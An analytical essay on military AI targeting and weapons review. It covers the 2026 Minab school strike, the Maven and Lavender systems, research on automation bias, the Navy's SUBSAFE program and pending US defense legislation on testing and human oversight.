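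*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the strike was probably approved, based on interviews with former military officials. The compound was likely on a target list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinize that list, and other people look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab, and people looking only at the old information would have had little reason to.

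Better information about the school existed. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A surveillance tool had detected the change, but nobody had transferred it to the target database. An analyst had questioned the assessment of the building as early as 2019, according to press reports cited in a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). Albergotti notes that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

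In hindsight, a new fence looks more significant than it would have among thousands of database entries. A former senior defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, but may not look at an entry again until someone considers a strike. A careful review in 2013 could therefore have been correct about the building and still contributed to the deaths in 2026.

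*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) gives a more damaging account. Its sources allege that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of them gave the reason as "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, but it was retelling CNN's report, not independently confirming it.

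If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a correct warning from their own software. That is the opposite of automation bias, and requiring a human to make the final decision would not have prevented it. Commanders may have feared losing surprise or leaving Iranian missiles free to fire. But they probably had time to recheck targets on a list compiled over decades. If rechecking one target takes an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 in a 40-hour week.

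### What part did AI play?

O'Connor reports that the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other data, and it can suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarize documents. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) states that humans select all the targets.

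None of this shows that a model proposed the school as a target. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report republished by Oman Observer. It also says that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

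Reports of "over-reliance on AI" could mean that a model misidentified the school, though there is little public evidence for that. They could also mean that software made it easier to turn an old list into a very large number of strikes before anyone had rechecked the entries. This seems more plausible, since Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it happened in this case. Lawfare published a similar argument that the main flaw is the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, and that AI can magnify existing errors by letting each operator engage more targets.

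The military also seems to have been slow to learn from the strike. Within a week, it had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. But according to Cohen's sources, by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a thorough review of all the intelligence. They also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination. An independent investigation makes sense for assigning blame, but in the meantime other entries in the same database could have contained the same kind of error.

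### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegations about hurried approval of AI-generated targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system, Lavender, that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it reportedly marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

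According to the officers, the army authorized wide use of these lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about five 40-hour weeks.

Such a check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone, two kinds of error the officers described. If the system marked 10 percent of the 37,000 by mistake, that would be 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The 10 percent figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were marked by mistake, the true rate could be about 7 to 14 percent, and that range assumes the staff had better information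 than the system did.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. The officers' and the military's descriptions of the software could both be partly true, because a database can include a score. The main disagreement is about how analysts used it. The officers spoke anonymously to one journalist, and the military has not published approval times or error rates that would settle this.

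### People who follow bad advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong recommendation, which press investigations can't. The largest experiment on a military task, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst before giving a final answer.

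Horowitz and Kahn found that people's trust in AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience were slightly more likely to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. This is a reason to be wary of a one-day AI course for officers, although the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test the effect of training. Task difficulty and the way the researchers described the system also affected people's choices.

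Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much stronger effects in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Across two experiments, 558 people briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. Although the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their judgment in 58 percent of disagreements in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The participants were members of the public who could no longer see the image, so an officer who can still see it should do better.

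Professionals are still susceptible to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

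The very experienced group corrected the supposed AI almost half the time, so expertise helped a great deal. But all three groups could see the image and were in no danger, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute to decide and were under threat.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. An officer who rejects a correct warning may let a missile launcher fire. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who surveyed students at two American war colleges, wrote in 2023 that officers may support using AI-enhanced weapons they don't trust. Distrust may therefore not lead to refusals. His survey measured attitudes rather than performance, and none of these experiments tested trained targeting staff at wartime speed.

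*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate.

Maven may once have been less accurate than human analysts. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Maven's figure dropped below 30 percent in bad conditions. Image recognition has improved since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to the current system. If Maven is now more accurate than the analysts, their approval might still be worth keeping, because a person can look up information outside the image and because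 a wrongful strike can be much worse than a missed target.

One proposed remedy is for officers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgment. But Holbrook's participants also judged first, and they still reversed their judgments most of the time when the robot disagreed. An army could require a second person to review every reversal, which would at least make these cases visible.

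### A hundred targets or a thousand

More AI proposals lead to more errors, even if people check each one just as carefully. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month of the war, an average of more than 400 a day. Many of those targets came from lists prepared before the war, so the figure gives a sense of scale rather than a count of AI proposals.

Suppose 10 percent of the targets that software proposes are wrong, and human reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones and approve all the correct ones. Both rates are invented, and the radiologists' results suggest that 80 percent may be too high. If the software proposes 100 targets a day, ten are wrong and the reviewers approve two of those. At 1,000 a day, they approve 20 of the 100 wrong targets.

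The same reviewers would also have a tenth of the time for each proposal. Ten people working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each of 100 proposals but only six minutes on each of 1,000. The table adds an assumption that having less time halves the detection rate to 40 percent. In the last row, half of the errors come from an out-of-date database that the reviewers also use, so they catch none of those errors.

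| Assumption | Wrong targets approved per day, 100 proposals | Wrong targets approved per day, 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 80% at either volume | 2 | 20 |
| Detection falls to 40% at the higher volume | 2 | 60 |
| Detection falls, and half of the errors come from a shared database | 6 | 80 |

In the second row, ten times as many proposals lead to 30 times as many wrongful strikes. An army could cut that number to 20 a day by hiring ten times as many reviewers, but the new reviewers would not catch errors from the shared database. To keep wrongful strikes at two a day without hiring anyone, the army would need software that is wrong only about once in 300 proposals. Supporters of the faster system can answer that it also finds 900 real targets a day instead of 90, and that some of those targets would otherwise kill people. This is a serious argument if the extra targets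 matter, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

More accurate software would reduce the number of wrong targets approved, but probably by less than the drop in its error rate, because people miss things more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 16 percent of the tools when one picture in ten contained one, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. If targeting staff missed errors at the same rates, cutting the software's error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would reduce the wrong targets approved per 1,000 proposals from 16 to 3, about a fivefold reduction instead of tenfold.

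Armed forces could measure how often approvers catch wrong targets by planting known ones in exercises, as airport security agencies do when they insert fake weapons into X-ray images. Measuring errors in real strikes would require a record of which ones used AI. When the monitoring group Airwars asked about American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, the US military said it couldn't tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning, according to the group. Without such a record, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes that used AI and strikes that didn't, or find out whether the people approving AI-assisted strikes are catching the software's mistakes.

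## When does review work, and is it worth the delay?

The strongest military evidence for strict review comes from US Navy submarines, though it concerns hardware rather than software. On April 10, 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed in the engine room and let in seawater, after which the reactor shut down. Later tests showed that ice could have blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Some analysts think an electrical failure came first.

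Before the submarine Thresher's final dive in 1963, shipyard workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound, then a new method, and found that about 14 percent were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints may have been substandard, as Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003. The Navy still sent the submarine to sea with most of the joints untested.

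In December 1963, the Navy created a certification program called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those a crew needs to recover from flooding. It excludes fires, weapons and the reactor, which has its own strict program. This narrow scope lets inspectors examine a limited number of parts very closely.

For each of those parts, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", a statement of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. A record might trace a valve to its batch of steel and show how that batch performed in the laboratory. An engineer's opinion that the valve is fine does not count, nor does an estimated probability of failure that nobody can check.

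SUBSAFE also divides authority. A program manager controls the money and the schedule but can choose only among options that a separate technical authority accepts. A safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed the rules. Its auditors examine each submarine before certification and audit the shipyards and other organizations that do the work. If a mechanic later opens a certified system, the yard must record what the mechanic disturbed and prove that it restored the system properly.

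### What the submarine record proves

The Navy has never lost a submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and had not received full certification. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 21 by now.

The comparison exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the 16 submarines were primitive or sank during the world wars. Only three sank between 1945 and 1963. One of those had a battery explosion and another collided with a ship, so the Thresher is the only clear case of the kind of accident SUBSAFE addresses. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, about 3.5 would be expected in the 63 years since, and the chance of seeing none would be 3 percent. Even that figure is too favorable to SUBSAFE, because measuring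 the old rate over a period that ends with the disaster that prompted the reform usually overstates it.

Other things besides SUBSAFE improved too. Britain has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began, although its fleet is much smaller. The Scorpion adds little to the comparison, since nobody knows why it sank, and an exploding torpedo or battery would have been outside SUBSAFE's scope. The Navy did not set up SUBSAFE's independent safety and quality office until the mid-1980s, when it also ordered a full evaluation of the program, so that office can't explain the first two decades without a loss.

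A near-disaster provides better evidence of how the program might save lives. In January 2005, the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed near Guam. One sailor died and many were hurt, but the pressure hull held and the crew was able to surface. Surviving such a collision requires a sound hull and a working system for emptying the tanks, and SUBSAFE checks both. The program has probably prevented at least one loss, but it's impossible to tell from the record how many.

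### The steel tests

From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. Prosecutors counted more than 240 affected batches, which according to press reports made up about half of the steel the foundry produced for the Navy. Thomas told investigators that it was stupid to require one of the tests to be done at 100 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. She pleaded guilty in 2021.

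SUBSAFE's paperwork was complete for those castings, and for 32 years nobody outside the foundry noticed that the numbers were false. In 2017, a colleague preparing to take over Thomas's job spotted suspicious results. No hull is known to have failed because of the steel, which suggests that the designers' safety margins were adequate. Some of the credit for SUBSAFE's record may therefore belong to those margins rather than to the inspections.

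Evidence that others can verify is much less useful if nobody verifies it. Retesting a few castings would probably have exposed the fraud. Assuming that bad castings reliably failed a second test, retesting five at random would have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one failure if half of the castings were bad. If only a tenth were bad, the chance would have been 41 percent, and the Navy would have needed to retest 29 to raise it to 95 percent.

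The records were still useful afterward, because they allowed the Navy to trace suspect castings to particular submarines and assess the risk to each.

Armies could repeat a supplier's tests more easily on software than on steel. The contractor for the hypothetical loitering munition could hand over a sealed copy of its model and all its recorded test images, and the Army could rerun the tests on a random sample of those images within hours. This would catch invented results, but it would not reveal that the test images omitted water tankers.

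### Six conditions that favor review

Comparing SUBSAFE with the reviews that failed suggests six conditions under which a review is likely to catch serious faults.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers know the hazard in advance | Flooding for submarines; nobody had set a temperature limit before Challenger's launch | Partly. Everyone fears a wrong target, but nobody can list all the images that would cause one |
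| Physical tests can reveal the fault | Ultrasound found bad joints; simulations of the 737 MAX left out alarms that pilots would face | Partly. Trials are possible, but an enemy can change the conditions |
| Reviewers are independent and collect some evidence themselves | SUBSAFE's auditors visit shipyards; the Nimrod's adviser signed unread reports | Weakly, after the cuts to the operational test office |
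| Reviewers can refuse | A submarine without certification can't dive to its full depth | On paper, for weapons that need the senior review; the Responsible AI Toolkit stops nothing |
| Accidents and near misses come back to reviewers | NASA measured its burned O-rings but explained them away | Poorly. Munitions destroy themselves, and strike records may not show whether AI played a part |
| Changes trigger a fresh check | SUBSAFE controls every reopened system; Boeing's assessment kept an old limit | Required after "substantial" changes, which the directive doesn't define for a retrained model |

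These conditions come from a few well-known cases, chosen partly because their outcomes were clear. The cases also differ in many other ways, so nobody can say which condition matters most or whether five would be enough.

Military AI does not fully meet any of the six conditions at present, which limits what we can learn from the civilian evidence. The detection rates in that evidence are probably too optimistic for a documentation package on a neural network, because the journal reviewers and software inspectors were reading text that contained the faults. The favorable results for surgical checklists carry over mainly to reminders of known steps. Airlines learn from an enormous number of flights under fairly similar conditions, and no army will have that many comparable uses of a new weapon to learn from.

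The evidence about how reviewers behave applies much better to AI systems. People signed papers they had not read in the Nimrod case, and people at Minot assumed that somebody else had checked. There is no reason to expect officials to be more careful because a system contains machine learning. They may be less careful, since fewer of them will understand what they are signing.

AI also differs from submarines because its software is copied. A bad casting weakens one part of one hull, but a bad update can, in a single day, put the same fault into every army munition that runs the software. On the other hand, engineers can test a model on a million recorded images at little cost, whereas the Navy can't test a submarine to failure that many times.

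The munition could have a small certification program modeled on SUBSAFE. Its boundary might include the search square, the timer, the cancel button and the software that arms the warhead. Any update that affected these parts would suspend the certification until someone retested them. The image-recognition model would remain outside the boundary and would need a different kind of evidence, including errors from actual use.

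### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, puts the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". Lawfare describes the strategy as centered on turning the armed forces into an "AI-first" fighting force. It treats slow approvals, including those for testing and certification, as obstacles that officials should tackle with wartime urgency. It calls for the Pentagon to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

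One argument against lengthy review is that soldiers can die because a better drone was still in review, just as they can die because a faulty one was fielded. Officials seldom have to answer for the delay, so they have a personal reason to delay too much. Supporters of faster review also point to rivals, chiefly China, that are adopting AI quickly. If an adversary gains a decisive advantage while American systems are still in review, the United States could lose a war even if its weapons are reliable.

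The most direct answer to critics of hasty fielding is that combat reveals faults that no review can find. Troops will use a system in ways its designers didn't imagine, and an enemy will respond in ways testers couldn't simulate. An army that fields an imperfect system early and repairs it every week may soon have a more reliable one than an army that spends two years testing the first version. This argument is stronger for neural networks, because reviewers can't find a network's faults by reading it.

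The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a similar problem, without endorsing the AI strategy. It says that American operations in 2026 exposed the slow purchase of new technology and the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons. It also cites thin munitions stocks and limited factory capacity, which a shorter review would not fix.

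When Hegseth launched the strategy, he also redefined Responsible AI as AI that gives "objectively truthful" results and that the department uses securely and within the law. The strategy also rejects models with ideological tuning. The Pentagon's 2020 principles had also called for AI to be reliable, traceable and governable. Governable means roughly that people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. Truthfulness is a poor standard for a targeting model, although a commander does need truthful answers. A model that mistakes one tanker in five for a launcher isn't lying, so a reviewer needs to know its error rate. The 2023 directive still refers to the older principles, so a program manager could reasonably wonder which standard applies.

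A directive, not a statute, requires the senior review, so a board with the power to waive requirements might in principle set it aside, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. It is unclear whether any board has tried to do this.

### What delay has cost

Supporters of faster fielding often cite the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon bought for Iraq. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of them because roadside bombs were destroying ordinary vehicles. The trucks did not become the Pentagon's top purchasing priority until May 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened. The Pentagon then ordered trucks from several manufacturers at once, tested them while factories were building more, and dropped designs that did badly. It eventually bought more than 20,000.

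Pentagon leaders credited the mine-resistant trucks with saving thousands of lives. Using records of Army units, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with moderately armored ones saved lives at a reasonable price, but that switching to the much more expensive mine-resistant trucks did not clearly reduce deaths further. Commanders may have sent the best-protected trucks down the most dangerous roads, which would have hidden some of the benefit. The number of lives the trucks saved is therefore disputed, but a two-year wait for better armor very likely led to some deaths.

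The wait for the trucks was mostly due to officials' reluctance, not testing. They doubted that the war would last, worried about the cost and preferred to add armor to the vehicles they had. Some of the trucks' faults appeared only in use. Of 66 accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, almost 40 were rollovers. The trucks were also too heavy for many Afghan roads, so the Pentagon had to order a lighter model.

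Ukraine provides evidence closer to AI. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software for steering drones during the last part of an attack had raised their success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figures come from people involved in the work, not from controlled trials, and may be too favorable. If they are roughly right, destroying 100 targets takes about 125 to 145 drones with the software and 500 to 1,000 without it. Delaying such software by several months would seriously hurt an army short of drones and trained pilots.

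The war in Ukraine also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Within about six weeks, Russian jamming had reduced that to 6 percent. A careful review before the shell arrived could have confirmed the 70 percent rate, but its findings would have been almost useless by the second month.

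But the Ukrainian approach of fast repair depends on quick feedback, so it works best for failures that users can see. A drone pilot usually knows within minutes that a drone has missed, and can tell the manufacturer that evening. But the pilot may never learn that a drone mistook one kind of truck for another, especially if it hit something behind enemy lines and lost its video link.

### When is the delay worth it?

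Both sides accept that delay and error can each kill people, so the two can be compared in lives. Suppose that a sound version of the loitering munition would save two soldiers' lives a month, and that 20 percent of munitions submitted for review have a serious fault. A three-month review then leads to an average of 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 4.8 deaths through delay. The average number of lives it saves is the share of faulty munitions (0.2), times the detection rate, times the number of people a faulty munition would kill before the army withdrew it. The table shows how large that last number must be for the review to save as many lives as are lost through the delay.

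| Detection rate | Three-month review | One-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 deaths | 27 deaths |
| 80% | 30 deaths | 10 deaths |

All the inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out sound munitions that reviewers reject. It also counts every life equally, although the soldiers saved and the civilians killed may come from different countries, and the law of war limits what an army may do to civilians to protect its own troops. Still, in the table, raising the detection rate from 30 to 80 percent helps about as much as cutting the review from three months to one. Reviewers could perhaps catch more failures and finish sooner if they stopped reading uninformative documents.

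How much review a system needs also depends on how soon an army would notice a fault. It would soon notice that a radar jammer doesn't work, and few people may die before engineers repair it. A munition that sometimes attacks buses could kill many people before anyone connected the incidents. The case for shortening review is therefore strong for the jammer but weak for the munition, unless the army can limit the harm while it learns how the weapon behaves.

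### Testing early

Much of the apparent conflict between testing and speed may come from testing late. In December 2025, GAO reported that 79 major Pentagon programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programs in 2019, shortly before the Pentagon revised its rules to emphasize speed. GAO argues that tests mostly reveal problems that began with optimistic plans, although programs often blame delays on what the tests find. Cutting tests would make schedules look better for a while but leave those problems in place.

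GAO studied how leading companies develop products that combine hardware and software. They design, test and redesign in repeated cycles until they have a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers would find useful, and then they improve it. GAO drew four lessons for weapons:

- bring testers in when a program is writing its acquisition strategy;
- test in repeated rounds, combining developmental and operational testing where possible;
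- give testers the digital models that the designers use;
- keep asking users what they need.

The Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases already included some of the four practices. Its rules for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending, largely left them out. GAO found the same gap in the main planning documents of eight weapons programs. It did not measure how much time the practices would save a weapons program. A poor first version of a weapon is also more likely to kill someone by mistake than a poor first version of a commercial product.

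Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the Pentagon and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy declined to require formal agreements on how users would give feedback, and planned instead to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives to test planning groups. In March 2026, according to GAO, all 13 were still open, with completion dates from the end of 2026 to January 2028. In a November 2025 memo, Hegseth called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements. Programs may still be able to test early and often under simpler requirements, but with less oversight, fewer outsiders would know whether they had.

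### Fielding in stages

A middle course is to field a system quickly but restrict what it may do until it has proved reliable enough to do more. After the Thresher sank, the Navy similarly kept uncertified submarines at sea but limited how deep they could dive. For the loitering munition, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the munition may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
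| 1 | Fly without a warhead and record what it would have attacked | 2,995 passes over harmless vehicles without one false attack |
| 2 | Propose a target for a soldier to confirm | Few rejected proposals, and an independent check of accepted ones |
| 3 | Attack by itself in open desert, for the first 100 launches | No wrongful attack, with targeting data transmitted before each dive |
| 4 | Attack by itself wherever testers have tried it | Monitoring, with an error rate at which units must stop |

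The first stage is attractive because it collects thousands of cases from a real war without killing anyone. If the passes are independent and representative, 2,995 passes without an error would show with 95 percent confidence that the munition attacks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless vehicles. Someone would still have to establish what each vehicle was. The second stage would also give troops something useful, perhaps months before the munition could have passed a full review.

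Limiting the third stage to 100 launches is likely to catch common faults but not rare ones. If 2 percent of launches end in a wrongful attack, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one in the first 100. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10 percent. With the more common fault, the limit would still mean about two wrongful attacks, instead of about 100 if the army sent out 5,000 munitions.

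Staging gives the enemy an early look at the weapon, and commanders in a difficult battle will want to skip stages. A stage can also become a formality if nobody has the power to hold a munition back. Retraining can make the first stage's results out of date, because the army may have replaced the model tested there by the third stage. Repeating the first stage on recorded flights for each new version would be a fairly quick remedy.

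GAO's idea of a minimum viable product fits this approach if "viable" includes being safe enough for the current stage. An early version of a munition could omit night vision, but it would need a working cancel button.

### The Senate's proposal

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to advance an annual defense bill that would write the review process into law, according to MeriTalk. A committee summary in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) lists standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository for incidents. The bill would also give a new command for drones some authority over testing. That could speed up trials, but it could also leave the command judging the effectiveness of weapons it wants.

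The provisions largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill differs from the Pentagon's directive in several ways.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
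| How long approval lasts | No fixed period | Three years |
| Operational test office | Oversees major and designated programs | Must ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions, whatever its acquisition route |

The expiry date is an improvement, because a program could no longer rely indefinitely on an old signature. But a contractor that updates its machine-learning model every two weeks would release 78 versions in the three years before an approval expires. The bill does require appropriate testing of changes made after the first operational tests, as directed by the operational test office. But it also treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved, and neither the bill nor the directive explains how to decide whether a retrained model is similar enough.

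The bill may not close the gap for targeting software either. It repeatedly refers to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which seems to include tools that only propose targets. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program office could argue that these tools fall under that exemption. Operator-supervised defenses against massed attacks would stay exempt, so a new Patriot system would probably still not need the review.

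Another clause lets the under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict. The drafters may have meant "no longer than". As written, the clause would allow the longest waivers when the weapon was being used most.

The committee also adopted substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that under the committee's text, systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could finally let the military say which strikes relied on AI.

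The repository would cover system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It could supply much of the feedback that military AI reviews now lack. For example, a unit in one region could learn that another had seen the munition turn toward a tanker. The repository would also have to record how often units used each system so that reviewers could calculate error rates, because five near misses in 50 launches is 1,000 times the rate of five in 50,000. Troops will probably report fewer near misses if they expect punishment, which is why civil aviation has long had a confidential reporting system that NASA runs separately from the regulator.

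### What survived in the defense bill

The full Senate never passed the committee's version. On July 14, senators voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its own bill on July 22, and negotiators combined it with the committee's text. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on December 8, and both chambers still had to approve it.

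The negotiated bill's title on research and testing contains neither the Senate's review process nor an incident repository, but negotiators may have put them elsewhere in the bill. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the policy on buying autonomous weapons and AI (Section 1647) and the requirement for human oversight of force (Section 1653) were among the provisions on cyber and AI, not those on testing. The House version also had an incident program, which would track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through use, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. The House paired it with a framework for rapidly deploying AI models on the Pentagon's own platforms. Since both chambers wanted some record of incidents, that idea had better prospects than the review process.

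Section 217 of the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a "test and evaluation repository." The House Armed Services Committee described its version as a central list of laboratories, ranges and other places to test weapons. Such a list might help a small contractor find a range, but it would not record failures.

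Other sections would affect testing more generally. Section 212 covers the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which the Pentagon took off its public website in July. Section 218 would revise an alternative route for testing designated programs. Section 238 would apply a simple form of staged fielding to the T-7, a new training jet, by keeping trainee pilots out of it until tests and corrective actions are complete.
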